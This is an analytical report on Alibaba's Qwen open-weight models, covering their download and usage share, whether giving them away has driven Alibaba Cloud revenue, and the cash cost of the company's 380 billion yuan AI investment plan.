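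Qwen's share was unusually high in February because Alibaba had just released Qwen3.5. Lambert and Brand put its usual share since May 2025 at 40% or more. Even 40% would be well ahead of Meta and Google, which had about 10% each. Spam distorted Lambert and Brand's data for June 2024 despite the filter.

Qwen is much less prominent on OpenRouter than in the download figures. OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one account, measures the tokens that models process, which is closer to actual use than a download is. In January 2026, the month of the 700 million announcement, DeepSeek had 31.1% of the open-model tokens in Lambert and Brand's data, the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2%, and all Chinese models together had 72.7%. Qwen and all the other Chinese developers, including Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, together made up the remaining 14.4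 percentage points.

Later reports are similar. In July, 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* reported that Chinese organisations had developed the six most popular models on OpenRouter, and named Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, but not Alibaba. In the autumn, the newest DeepSeek and GLM models together handled about a fifth of the OpenRouter requests that Hugging Face examined.

OpenRouter usage is an imperfect measure of Qwen's popularity. Lambert and Brand received figures only for the ten most used open models each month, which puts Qwen at a disadvantage because its users are spread over many models. A developer who runs a 2-billion-parameter model on a laptop does not need OpenRouter, and companies that buy directly from Alibaba Cloud do not appear in its figures. Still, if Qwen had led in paid requests by as much as it led in downloads, at least some of its models should have ranked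 near the top.

Lambert and Brand argue that all the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads. This is true of countries, since Chinese models overtook American ones in both usage and downloads in 2025, but less true of individual companies. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash went from nothing to 27.2% of OpenRouter's open-model tokens within about a month of its release, without a comparable number of downloads.

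In a post announcing its August report, reproduced by traeai (2026), Hugging Face ranked Qwen first and Google's Gemma second for "local inference", meaning use on a person's own computer. Among research papers at the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, three times as many used only open-weight models as used only closed ones, according to 凤凰网, though that figure covers all open models and not just Qwen.

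Named users are the most concrete evidence of Qwen's adoption. The Chinese carmaker BYD has built Qwen into a dashboard assistant, and Airbnb, Perplexity and Nvidia also use it, according to the magazine essay *So Long, GPT-5. Hello, Qwen*. Qwen was also used for visual effects at the Spring Festival Gala, China's most-watched television programme, according to an account published by the World Internet Conference (2025) and apparently written by Alibaba. These examples show that large organisations trust Qwen with real work, but not how much of that work it does, and a company like Airbnb may use several models at once.

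### How secure is first place?

Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads for Google in 2026 and 227 million for Meta. Qwen's total was 4.9 times Google's. Automation inflates all three figures, but it would have to inflate Qwen's nearly five times as much as Google's to erase Qwen's lead. That is unlikely, because Google and Meta also publish small models that developers use in automated tests. Qwen also ranks first in Lambert and Brand's separate count, with almost twice as many downloads as Meta's Llama by March. They say Qwen overtook Llama in September 2025, while Xinhua says it did so in October.

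AIBase's claim about December needs a correction. Lambert and Brand confirm that Qwen had more downloads that month than the eight companies AIBase named combined, 87.5 million to 61.3 million. But the eight did not include Google, whose downloads averaged about 60 million a month in 2026. If Google had even 27 million in December, Qwen had fewer downloads than all nine combined. The eight were probably not the next most popular developers, at least if one counts all of Google's models and not only its language models.

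Alibaba's wider claim that Qwen is the most used open model family in the world is unproven. It is very probably true of models that people download and run themselves. For models that customers pay to use over the internet, OpenRouter's data suggest that DeepSeek and others are used more, but only Alibaba knows how many tokens its own cloud adds to Qwen's total.

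## Whether open models have brought in cloud revenue

Alibaba's cloud business grew faster in each quarter from September 2025 to September 2026, and its profit margin rose from 9% to 14.5%. Growth in sales to outside customers rose from 29% to 64%. This is roughly what supporters of free models had predicted, but Alibaba was also renting out AI computing power during a shortage, and its results do not separate customers who came through a free Qwen model from those who would have come anyway.

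### Five quarters of results

In the table, the profit margin is adjusted EBITA divided by revenue.

| Quarter to | Cloud revenue, billion yuan | Growth | External growth | AI-related revenue, billion yuan (share of external revenue) | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 39.8 | 34% | 29% | More than doubled | 9.0% |
| December 2025 | 43.3 | 36% | 35% | More than doubled | 9.0% |
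| March 2026 | about 41.6 | 38% | 40% | about 9 (30%) | Below 11.6% |
| June 2026 | 48.4 | 45% | 45% | 12.4 (35%) | 11.6% |
| September 2026 | 61.0 | 53% | 64% | 17.9 (about 38%) | 14.5% |

Alibaba (2026) gives the December figures, and *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports most of the September 2026 figures. Two of the March entries are estimates. The revenue figure is the 30.1 billion yuan of a year earlier plus 38% growth, and the AI figure is based on the assumption that outside customers brought in 73% of cloud revenue, as they did in June.

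The 38% share for September 2026 is also a calculation. Sales to Alibaba's own businesses grew 23%, according to DoNews' *AI 云半年进账 1094 亿之后*. For total revenue to have grown 53%, outside customers must have paid about 47.7 billion yuan, or 78% of the total.

From the June 2026 quarter, the cloud figures also include T-Head, Alibaba's chip-design business. Alibaba (2026) restated the year-earlier figures to match, so the growth rates of 45% and 53% include T-Head in both years, but the first three rows of the table exclude it. The change makes almost no difference to revenue, probably because T-Head sells mostly to Alibaba's own cloud, but it affects profit slightly more. Growth of 121% to 8.8 billion yuan implies a restated profit of about 4.0 billion for September 2025, compared with the 3.6 billion first reported. With T-Head included in both periods, the margin rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

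That answers part of the sceptics' complaint in January about thin margins. Alibaba's cloud margin is still about half of Amazon's, which DoNews puts at around 30%, and less than half of the 31% needed to justify CMB International's valuation of the cloud at 30 times profit. Eddie Wu is aiming for a 20% margin and more than $100 billion in external revenue by 2030. External revenue was running at about $28 billion a year in the September 2026 quarter, so it would have to grow by roughly 38% a year. Wu expects the cloud to grow by 30% to 45% in 2027, and 饶 reports that new export controls on computing power are one reason for the caution.

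### What Alibaba credits for the growth

External revenue rose by about 18.6 billion yuan in the year to September 2026. AI-related revenue more than doubled to 17.9 billion, so it accounted for at least 9 billion of the increase, or about half. The last two quarters allow a closer estimate, because Alibaba gave an AI figure for both. Between them, external revenue rose by about 12 billion yuan and AI-related revenue by 5.5 billion, so more than half of the increase in external revenue came from products that Alibaba does not class as AI.

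Some of those other sales still depend on AI. Wu said on the August earnings call that AI agents also increase demand for ordinary processors, storage, databases and networking, according to StatementDog's transcript, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. Alibaba's managers had made the same point in November 2025, according to VectorShift's *2026 Q2 summary*.

The next table lists the causes that Alibaba and the press have given, and how each might relate to free models.

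| Cause of growth | Evidence | Possible link to free Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | Rent computers to train and run models | Weak, since they develop their own models |
| Internet, car, robotics, finance and biotech companies | Named in the September 2026 results | Plausible, since such companies do use Qwen |
| Higher prices | Managers cite pricing power while computing is scarce | Weak, unless customers pay more to run Qwen |
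| Paid model services | More than 16 billion yuan a year by August 2026 | Partial, since these include closed and rival models |
| Ordinary computing and storage | Demand from AI agents | Indirect |
| Computing equipment | Sales up 55% in the September 2026 quarter | Possible, if buyers run open models on it |

Equipment sales make up a sizable share of Alibaba's cloud revenue. External revenue grew 64%, while recurring revenue, which excludes equipment, grew 67%, according to 程 (2026), in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*. Equipment sales grew 55%, which implies that they made up about a quarter of external revenue a year earlier. Because the rates are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from a sixth to a third. Alibaba may earn something from companies that want to run a model on their own premises by selling them equipment, but it doesn't report which models the buyers run.

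A free model would most obviously lead customers to buy paid model services, which grew quickly in 2026. The number of tokens customers processed on Alibaba's model platform rose sixfold in three months, and managers expected model services to become the cloud division's largest product, according to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. In August, model services and some AI applications were together bringing in more than 16 billion yuan a year, and Alibaba was aiming for 30 billion by the end of the year.

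But 16 billion yuan was about a third of AI-related revenue at the June quarter's rate, and about 11% of all external revenue. It also includes revenue from Alibaba's closed models and other developers' models, so the part that came from open Qwen models is unknown. Managers said on the August call that Alibaba's own models brought in most of the revenue from model services, that other companies' models brought in a considerable amount, and that the profit margins were similar. If a company downloads Qwen and runs it on bare servers rented from Alibaba, the 16 billion excludes its spending, which counts as computing.

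Alibaba's Wu said on the call that the company believes a thriving open-source ecosystem "drives greater demand for our cloud computing services", but gave no figures. In a more tentative statement published the same day, Alibaba (2026) described Qwen's openness as turning adoption into "cloud monetization opportunities" over the long run. The only numbers given with that claim are three billion downloads and 300,000 derivative models, which measure adoption, not sales.

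### Growth during a shortage

Wu expected demand for computing power to keep exceeding supply, and said the industry did not expect the shortage to end before 2030. Even chips that Alibaba had bought in 2018 were running at full capacity. The shortage makes it hard to credit free models with much of the recent growth. Joe Tsai compared cloud customers to hotel guests, and a hotel that is always full can earn more only by adding rooms or raising its prices. Alibaba did both, installing more servers and charging more for AI products.

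Free models could still have helped Alibaba charge more. Wu argued that Alibaba's models were good enough to support higher prices when customers signed or renewed contracts, though this reasoning applies equally to closed models. If Alibaba earns a similar margin from running other developers' models, customers are probably paying mostly for scarce computing power.

Alibaba also said it had cut back on low-margin business, so some customers it might once have wanted were no longer worth serving. While computing power is scarce, a developer who arrives through a free model may only replace another customer. The models should matter more to cloud revenue once computing power is plentiful and cloud companies have to compete for users again.

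The longer history is ambiguous. Alibaba's AI-related revenue has at least doubled year on year for 13 quarters in a row, starting with the September quarter of 2023. Alibaba released its first open model in August of that year. The timing fits the optimists' account, but interest in AI was rising everywhere after ChatGPT's release, and closed models were selling too.

Growth in the cloud business as a whole took much longer to pick up. DoNews describes it as stuck in single digits two years before the latest results, when Alibaba had been releasing open models for more than a year and had just released 100 at once. Some delay is to be expected, since companies need time to test a model and build with it. But the acceleration matches the rise in AI spending and in Alibaba's own investment at least as well as it matches the releases. The 64% growth in external revenue was the fastest in nearly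 six years, according to 东方财富网's *阿里云：单季收入突破600亿元，AI收入连续13个季度三位数增长* (2026), so Alibaba Cloud was growing about this fast around the end of 2020, before Qwen existed.

### Chinese rivals with fewer open models

If open models bring in customers, Alibaba's cloud business should grow faster than those of rivals that release fewer of them. The two most useful comparisons, with ByteDance and Tencent, are hard to make because ByteDance is a private company and Tencent reports its cloud revenue together with payments and other business services.

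Two smaller companies offer a rough comparison for the September quarter of 2025. Baidu, which had released some open models but far fewer than Alibaba, grew its AI cloud infrastructure business by a little over 30%. Kingsoft Cloud, which mainly rents out computing power and does a good deal of business with its affiliate Xiaomi, also grew by a little over 30%. Alibaba's external cloud revenue grew 29%. Both rivals were much smaller, which makes fast growth easier, but Alibaba had no visible advantage that quarter, even though Qwen had just overtaken Meta's Llama in downloads. Alibaba's cloud growth rate has more than doubled since then, so a comparison for 2026 might be more favorable to it.

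If Qwen drew AI customers to Alibaba in particular, the company should have a much larshare of China's AI cloud market than of its cloud market as a whole. The difference is small. Omdia puts Alibaba's share of the AI cloud market in 2025 at 38.1%, according to Alibaba, and its share of the whole cloud market at about 36%. However, the two estimates may not cover quite the same period, and Qwen could have raised both shares, because AI customers also buy storage and databases.

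ByteDance's success with closed models is the biggest challenge to Alibaba's argument. The research firm IDC estimated that ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine, handled about half of the tokens that Chinese public clouds processed for customers in the first half of 2025, and Alibaba Cloud about a quarter. ByteDance's main models, the Doubao family, are closed. A company can therefore win many paying users without giving away its best-known models, at least if it charges low prices and has popular apps of its own. Alibaba's share might have been smaller without open models, but they did not put it ahead of ByteDance.

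DoNews also asks how much of Alibaba's 64% growth came from price cuts, since ByteDance, Tencent and Huawei were all competing hard. The rising margin suggests that little of it did. A company cutting prices to win business would not normally increase its margin by nearly three percentage points in one quarter, although lower costs from Alibaba's own chips could have offset some discounts.

### Users who pay Alibaba nothing

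Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1, the Qwen derivative that Alibaba cited in January, shows that Qwen can be used without bringing Alibaba any revenue. Nvidia makes the leading AI chips and had no need to rent any from Alibaba. Anyone who downloads Cosmos-Reason1 can run it wherever they like, so Alibaba may earn nothing from those users either.

Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta had used Qwen, along with open models from Google and OpenAI, to train a new model code-named Avocado. This was good publicity for Qwen and may have persuaded other companies that the models were worth trying, but Meta is a competitor with its own data centres, and it was using Alibaba's research without charge.

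Other cloud companies can earn money from Qwen. In September 2025 Amazon added several Qwen3 models to Bedrock, its service for renting AI models. Customers pay Amazon for the tokens, and the Apache licence doesn't require Amazon to pay Alibaba. For an American company that already keeps its data with Amazon, using Bedrock is much easier than opening an account with a Chinese cloud, so a Qwen user who wants to pay for hosting may never consider Alibaba.

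Alibaba does the same with models from DeepSeek and other developers. Its cloud runs Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, on the same kind of servers as Qwen3.8-Max.

### Where free use may have led to sales

Car makers provide some of the best circumstantial evidence that Alibaba's open models have brought in cloud revenue. BYD and NIO use Qwen in their dashboard assistants, according to DoNews, and Alibaba names car makers among the customers behind its cloud growth. A car company might begin with a small open model that runs inside the vehicle and later rent servers for harder questions. But car makers also need a lot of computing power to develop self-driving systems, whichever model their assistants use, so they could be adding to Alibaba's cloud growth even if neither BYD nor NIO started with a free model.

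In South-East Asia, the best-known adopter is AI Singapore, a government-backed research programme. In November 2025 it released a version of Sea-Lion, its language model for the region, built on the open Qwen3-32B. Alibaba helped, and gained a relationship with a public body in a market where it sells cloud services, which could lead to contracts. But the model's attraction was that a compressed version could run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, so schools and small firms can use it without renting a server. Arcee-VyLinh, the Vietnamese model that Alibaba cited in January, is even smaller. Both models are good evidence that open models attract users in the region, but they do not show that those users became paying customers.

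Qwen is due to become part of Apple's AI features for Chinese users in December 2026, through an iPhone software update. DoNews doubts that this will bring in much profit, because each question uses Alibaba's computing power. Even if the deal were profitable, it would be weak evidence that open models bring in revenue, because Apple negotiated with Alibaba as a partner and could have done so if every Qwen model had been closed.

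Alibaba's newer paid products seem to rely mostly on customers it already has. Alibaba says QwenWork, its AI assistant for offices, reaches companies through Alibaba Cloud and the workplace app DingTalk. Accio, an AI tool for merchants who trade across borders, had 100,000 paying businesses by the September 2026 quarter, twice as many as a quarter earlier, according to 程. Alibaba has served such merchants through its wholesale sites for two decades, so it could reach them without Hugging Face.

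T-Head's chips may be a more promising way to turn free models into sales, if they let Alibaba run Qwen more cheaply than other clouds can. More than 650 outside customers had used the chips through Alibaba Cloud by August 2026, and Wu says developing the chips and models together has already made the AI business more efficient. But Kimi K3 also runs on the chips, so the advantage may come more from them than from Qwen.

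### The cost of the models

The cloud division's profits exclude most of the cost of developing Qwen. Since June 2026 Alibaba has reported its model laboratories, the Qwen app and QwenWork together as a division called AI Labs and Applications. In the September 2026 quarter this division had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan, up 51%, and lost 10.5 billion yuan. The table combines this division's losses with the cloud division's profits, using the restated figures for 2025.

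| Adjusted EBITA, billion yuan | Cloud | AI Labs and Applications | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| June quarter 2025 | 2.4 | −3.2 | −0.8 |
| September quarter 2025 | about 4.0 | −3.4 | +0.6 |
| June quarter 2026 | 5.6 | −13.9 | −8.2 |
| September quarter 2026 | 8.8 | −10.5 | −1.7 |

Together the two divisions made a small profit in September 2025 and a loss a year later, even though cloud profit more than doubled. But the loss shrank between June and September 2026. Alibaba's chief financial officer, Toby Xu, had predicted in August that training and marketing would become more efficient.

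At the cloud unit's 14.5% margin, Alibaba would need 72 billion yuan of quarterly revenue, more than the unit's total sales, to cover a loss of 10.5 billion. New business may be more profitable than average. Over the year to September 2026, the unit's profit rose by about 4.8 billion yuan on 21 billion of additional revenue, a margin of 23%. At that margin, covering the loss would take about 46 billion yuan of revenue, nearly everything outside customers paid.

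Open models account for at most part of the loss. Alibaba attributed the increase to investment in AI and the computing cost of the Qwen app, which is mostly free for consumers. The division also develops closed models and office software. Alibaba would still bear most of these costs if it stopped releasing model weights. Some of the loss may also be revenue for the cloud division, if the laboratories pay it for computing, though that would count as internal revenue.

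The extra cost of openness is therefore much smaller than 10.5 billion yuan a quarter, and so is the revenue needed to justify it. If free models brought in even 5% of external revenue, that would be 2.4 billion yuan a quarter and, at a 23% margin, about 550 million of profit. That profit could easily exceed the cost of publishing files and supporting developers. It is much harder to say whether it exceeded the sales Alibaba lost by not charging for those models. Free models can be a sensible choice for Alibaba even if they contribute little to its growth and don't cover the cost of its laboratories.

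### Data that would settle the question

The most useful figure would be the share of new cloud customers who had used an open Qwen model before they signed up. Alibaba could estimate it by asking them or by matching cloud accounts with ModelScope accounts.

Suppose 40% of Alibaba's new AI customers had tried a free Qwen model first. That figure would need a comparison group. If 40% of similar companies that chose Tencent or ByteDance had also tried one, it would not suggest that Qwen steered anyone towards Alibaba. If only 15% of them had, the case would be much stronger, though companies that already preferred Alibaba might also be more likely to try its models.

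Alibaba could also report its revenue from model services separately for open Qwen models, closed Qwen models and models from other developers. Investors could then see whether customers pay Alibaba for models that are free elsewhere. Figures on customers' spending over time would help too, since a customer who starts with a free model and leaves after three months brings in little revenue.

Alibaba sold access to Qwen3.8-Max for about a week before it published the weights, so comparing paid use before and after publication could give some evidence of the effect on cloud revenue. If paid use fell afterwards, customers were probably moving to their own servers or to other clouds. If it rose faster than it had for earlier closed models, the free release may have attracted new customers. A week is a short baseline, and any new flagship draws curious users, so Alibaba would need to repeat the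 comparison over several releases.

Cloud sales by country would also help show whether open models have brought in revenue. If Alibaba's cloud sales grew fastest in the foreign markets where developers had adopted Qwen most, after allowing for new data centres there, that would be better evidence than any download total.

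## The 380 billion yuan investment and its cost in cash

Alibaba has to buy servers before it can earn cloud revenue from them, and it has been spending on them faster than its businesses bring in cash. In the September 2026 quarter, its capital expenditure was 50.5 billion yuan and its free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion. Eddie Wu expects the group to generate cash again in the second half of 2028, more than three years after it pledged to invest 380 billion yuan.

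### How the pledge changed

In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, mainly on chips, servers and data centres. According to 饶, that was more than it had spent on these in the previous ten years. The promised spending averages about 127 billion yuan a year, compared with less than 38 billion a year over the earlier decade.

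For more than a year, every change to the plan was an increase. Wu said in September 2025 that Alibaba would add to the 380 billion yuan. On the November earnings call, Ronald Keung of Goldman Sachs pointed out that the company had already spent about 120 billion in four quarters, and asked whether the plan still stood. Wu replied that 380 billion might be too low and that he would not rule out spending more, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Alibaba Group Q2 2026 Earnings Report* (2025). The 120 billion overstates progress on the pledge because those four quarters began in October 2024, before Alibaba made it.

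On 29 January 2026 LatePost reported that Alibaba was considering investing 480 billion yuan, 26% more than the original 380 billion. The number came from an unnamed source, according to Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba is considering increasing its investment in AI infrastructure and cloud computing* (2026). In May Alibaba said that it would invest more than 380 billion. In September Wu set a longer-term goal of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032, measured by the electricity the centres can draw. Twenty gigawatts is roughly the output of 20 large nuclear reactors.

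Alibaba first warned of a cut on 19 November 2026, when Wu told investors that new American export controls might force the company to lower both the 20-gigawatt goal and its investment plans, according to 顾昭玮's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026).

### What the servers are for

Joe Tsai argues that free models attract users who need computing power, which helps to fill Alibaba's data centres. Alibaba also needs them to train each new generation of Qwen, and to run the models for paying customers and in its own apps.

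In November 2025, Wu explained how Alibaba allocated its scarce servers. Training its own models came first, because he thought better models brought in new customers and new uses. Bailian, the platform that sells access to models, was also a high priority because its many customers share the same servers and can keep them busy around the clock. Among customers who rent servers directly, Alibaba favoured those who also bought storage and data services. Customers who only wanted a graphics processor (GPU, the main type of AI chip) to run a model had lower priority.

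This order of priority weakens the argument that free models fill data centres. A developer who downloads Qwen and rents a GPU to run it is the kind of customer Tsai describes, but would be among the last Alibaba served during a shortage. Free models suit the plan better when they attract a company that will also keep its data on Alibaba's cloud.

Alibaba does not say how much of its capital expenditure supports open models. Wu said customers use the servers to train and run models, and that the servers also support Bailian and Alibaba's own apps, such as Taobao and the map service Amap. He said revenues and margins differ so much among these uses that he could not give a stable ratio of spending to sales.

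Cloud revenue is a rough guide to how Alibaba's capital expenditure is divided among uses. In the September 2026 quarter, about 22% of cloud revenue came from Alibaba's own businesses, 29% from AI-related products and 49% from other sales to outside customers. Paid model services and some AI applications, the category that includes access to open Qwen models, were bringing in about 8% of cloud revenue in the summer. If capital expenditure were divided in the same way, this category would account for about 4 billion of the 50.5 billion yuan spent in the quarter, including spending on closed models and other developers' models.

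The true share is probably higher, since AI servers are expensive and some customers run Qwen on servers they rent directly. But even if it were four times as high, two-thirds of the spending would serve other demand, so Alibaba would need most of these data centres even if it had never released an open model.

### Where the cash went

The table shows five quarters in billions of yuan, leaving out the December 2025 quarter. Capital expenditure for the March 2026 quarter is estimated by adding the free cash outflow to cash from operations.

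| Quarter to | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 20.7 | 38.7 | −18.8 |
| September 2025 | 10.1 | 31.5 | −21.8 |
| March 2026 | 9.4 | about 27 | −17.3 |
| June 2026 | 22.9 | 67.7 | −44.7 |
| September 2026 | 15.7 | 50.5 | −34.5 |

Over these five quarters, Alibaba spent about 215 billion yuan on capital expenditure, and cash from its operations covered only 37% of that. The rest came from its savings, loans and, eventually, new shareholders.

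Capital expenditure has become the main cause of the outflow. In 2025 Alibaba was also losing large sums on cheap meal deliveries. By the September 2026 quarter those losses had shrunk and cash from operations had risen 55% from a year earlier, but capital expenditure had risen 60%. Customers' advance payments for cloud services also reduced the outflow, according to 陈杨园's *阿里最新财报* (2026). Those payments are a good sign of demand, but Alibaba still has to provide the services without being paid again.

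Alibaba attributed the increase in its capital spending partly to higher prices for chip components, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). It also cited faster expansion, the timing of purchases and additional ordinary processors for AI agents. At the higher component prices, 380 billion yuan buys less computing power than it would have in February 2025.

Capital expenditure was 22% of the group's revenue in the June and September quarters of 2026. Chelsey Tam assumed an average of 15% over three years when she raised Morningstar's valuation in September 2025.

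Alibaba will probably still meet its original pledge even if it cuts its plans. The 215 billion yuan is already 57% of the 380 billion pledged, excluding the December 2025 quarter. If the three years end in March 2028, Alibaba would miss the target only if it spent less than 28 billion yuan a quarter from October 2026, under half its recent rate. These totals cover the whole group, so they include some spending unrelated to AI or the cloud, but probably not enough to change the result. A cut would have more effect on what Alibaba builds after 2028.

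### Selling new shares

Alibaba held 573.9 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of September 2025, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba profit slumps as investment in instant retail and AI widens*. The chief financial officer, Toby Xu, put net cash at $41 billion, which means debt equaled about half of the total. Alibaba reported that the total had fallen to 474.5 billion yuan by June 2026, even though the company took out a net 11 billion yuan in bank loans that quarter.

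In August 2026 Alibaba raised HK$80 billion (about 69 billion yuan) in a placement of new shares with selected investors. It said it would spend all the money on AI, mainly on infrastructure. The placement raised less than the 79 billion yuan that flowed out in the June and September quarters combined. Alibaba had 487.9 billion yuan at the end of September and would have had about 419 billion without the placement.

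Issuing new shares diluted existing shareholders, so each old share now entitles its owner to a smaller part of the company's profit. 凤凰网 calculated that the average number of shares in the September quarter was 3.1% higher than a year before. In the same quarter, Alibaba spent $221 million buying back shares, about 2% of what it had raised by issuing new ones.

The company is in no danger of running out of money soon. If it kept losing about 40 billion yuan a quarter, it would use up 277 billion by the end of June 2028 and have about 211 billion left, before counting its debts. At 60 billion a quarter, it would have only 68 billion left and almost certainly have to borrow or sell more shares well before then. The higher rate is possible because Wu expects spending to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028.

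### Writing off 380 billion yuan: an illustration

If Alibaba spent 380 billion yuan and everything it bought lasted five years, depreciation (the cost spread evenly over those years) would reduce profit by 76 billion yuan a year. The cloud division's revenue in the September 2026 quarter was equivalent to about 244 billion yuan a year, so depreciation on the pledged spending alone would equal 31% of that revenue. If the equipment lasted only four years, the annual charge would be 95 billion yuan, or 39% of revenue. Buildings last much longer than five years, but AI chips may become outdated sooner.

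Most of this cost has yet to appear in Alibaba's accounts. The best available measure is the gap between adjusted EBITDA and adjusted EBITA, two profit figures that differ mainly by depreciation. In the June 2026 quarter the gap was 11.8 billion yuan, up from 6.9 billion a year earlier. At that rate, it would be about 47 billion a year for the entire group, including its warehouses and older equipment.

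At the end of September, Alibaba had at most 165 billion of the 380 billion yuan left to spend. Spread over five years, that would add as much as 33 billion a year in depreciation, nearly equal to the cloud division's annualised profit of 35 billion. Growth should cover the increase, since cloud revenue would rise by about 73 billion even at 30%, the bottom of Wu's range for 2027. But if growth fell far below that, the division's profit margin could shrink quickly.

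### Can Alibaba recover its money in three years?

Wu has said that returns on AI computing are fairly certain and that Alibaba should recover its investment within three years. Testing the three-year claim means adding depreciation back to profit, because depreciation is a non-cash expense.

Recovering 380 billion yuan in three years would require about 127 billion yuan of cash a year. After 76 billion of depreciation, that would leave a profit of about 51 billion, roughly 1.4 times what the whole cloud division earns now. The comparison is harsh on Alibaba, however, because much of the equipment is new or not yet bought.

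A fairer test is to compare one year's investment with the growth in cash earnings that followed. Alibaba spent about 120 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure in the four quarters to September 2025. Between the June quarters of 2025 and 2026, the cloud division's quarterly profit rose by 3.2 billion and the group's depreciation by 4.9 billion. If all the extra depreciation came from the cloud division, which is a generous assumption, the division's cash earnings rose by 8.1 billion a quarter, or about 33 billion a year. At that rate, Alibaba would recover the 120 billion in 3.7 years.

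The next table repeats the calculation with September's higher cloud profit but keeps the June increase in depreciation. It also shows the result after subtracting the increased losses of AI Labs and Applications, the division that develops Qwen and runs the Qwen app.

| Basis for the estimate | Extra cash a year, billion yuan | Time to recover 120 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud, June quarter | 33 | 3.7 years |
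| Cloud, September quarter | 39 | 3.1 years |
| Cloud and AI Labs, June quarter | −10 | Never |
| Cloud and AI Labs, September quarter | 11 | 11 years |

Wu's claim is therefore plausible for the servers alone, but not if the cost of the models and the Qwen app is included. There is good reason to include at least part of that cost, because the cloud division may charge AI Labs for computing when people use the Qwen app for free. The division's investment would then appear to be paying off even though no money had entered the group.

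The estimates are rough in other ways too. Some of the growth in profit came from older equipment or from the higher prices Alibaba could charge during the shortage, which makes the new servers look more profitable than they are. But Alibaba had probably not installed everything it bought, so some of the 120 billion had not begun to earn anything.

Even an investment that pays for itself in three years is good only if the servers keep working well beyond the third year. The table shows the annual return on equipment that brings in the same amount of cash every year and is worth nothing at the end of its life.

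| Time to recover the cost | Lasts 4 years | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 13% | 20% | 24% |
| 3.7 years | 3% | 11% | 16% |
| 5 years | Loss | 0% | 5% |

Wu said in November 2025 that GPUs three to five years old were still running at full capacity across the industry. If that remains true, Alibaba's returns could be very good. But customers may be renting old chips because they cannot get new ones, in which case the old chips would be the first to lose customers when the shortage ended.

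### Why cash could flow out until 2028

A company that recovers the cost of each server in three years can still have negative cash flow for longer than that if it keeps buying more. Suppose it invests 100 billion yuan in the first year, 150 billion in the second and 200 billion in every later year, and each investment brings back a third of its cost in every following year. The company would spend 100 billion yuan more than it took in during the first year, about 117 billion more in each of the next two and 50 billion more in the fourth. Its cash flow would first turn positive in the fifth year, at about 17 billion.

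Alibaba's cash from operations in the September 2026 quarter would have to more than triple to cover that quarter's capital expenditure. Growth in the cloud business could provide much of the increase by September 2028. If cloud revenue grows 38% in the first year and 50% in the second, the cloud margin reaches 18%, and capital expenditure stays at about 50 billion yuan a quarter, the cloud's quarterly profit would rise by about 14 billion yuan. Two years of new equipment would also add about 20 billion yuan a quarter in depreciation, which uses no cash. Together these would raise quarterly cash from operations from about 16 billion yuan to 50 billion, enough to cover capital expenditure.

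If growth were 30% in both years and the margin did not improve, Alibaba would still have a cash outflow of about 9 billion yuan a quarter. Both cases ignore taxes and assume that the rest of the group produces as much cash as it does now. The rest of the group could produce more, since Jiang Fan, who runs the e-commerce division, aims to halve its fast-delivery losses next year and make that business profitable in the year to March 2029.

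Wu's forecast of positive cash flow in the second half of 2028 is therefore achievable, but it leaves little room for slower growth or a large increase in spending. Alibaba's finance chief, Xu, has become more cautious. In November 2025 he said the company was reinvesting its free cash flow "to be a leader in AI". A year later he spoke of investing prudently, improving the return on capital and restoring positive free cash flow as early as possible, according to 信報's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%*.

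### Is supply the real limit?

Wu has responded to fears of overbuilding by saying that Alibaba cannot build fast enough. In November 2025 he said the shortage extended to chip factories and the makers of memory, storage and processors, which would need at least two or three years to catch up. He saw little risk of an AI bubble in that time.

Alibaba's behaviour fits this account. LatePost's source said the company was "using trucks to transport purchased GPUs" overseas, and that at its most aggressive it had bought large numbers of RTX 4090s, graphics cards made for gamers, to run AI models. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 when compressed to 4 bits but far too little for the flagship models. A cloud company would probably not choose these cards if it could get enough data-centre chips.

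The shortage makes it unlikely that Alibaba's new servers will stand idle in the next year or two. It is weaker evidence that they will pay for themselves over five years, because Alibaba is buying while components are expensive and other cloud companies are adding capacity too. If supply catches up in 2028, customers will be able to bargain for lower prices while Alibaba is still depreciating the expensive equipment. Free models would then matter more than they do now, because Alibaba would have spare servers that needed users.

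### The effect of export controls

The American rule that led to Wu's warning came out on 16 November 2026, three days before Alibaba's results. It applies to any data centre in the world that might supply computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. Such data centres need a licence to obtain advanced AI chips and servers, and those already supplying these companies have 90 days to get one. The rule therefore threatens both Alibaba's own data centres abroad and its ability to rent capacity from others.

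Alibaba's main alternative is T-Head, its chip-design business. T-Head plans to release its next AI chip, the Zhenwu V900, in the first quarter of 2027, and to bring its new generation into large-scale production during 2027 and 2028. Wu said Alibaba had made better progress with domestic computing than first expected. He expects most of Alibaba's additional AI computing power after 2027 to come from T-Head, and hopes this will bring cloud growth back to 50% or more in 2028. T-Head has filed confidentially to go public, which could bring in outside money for the expansion.

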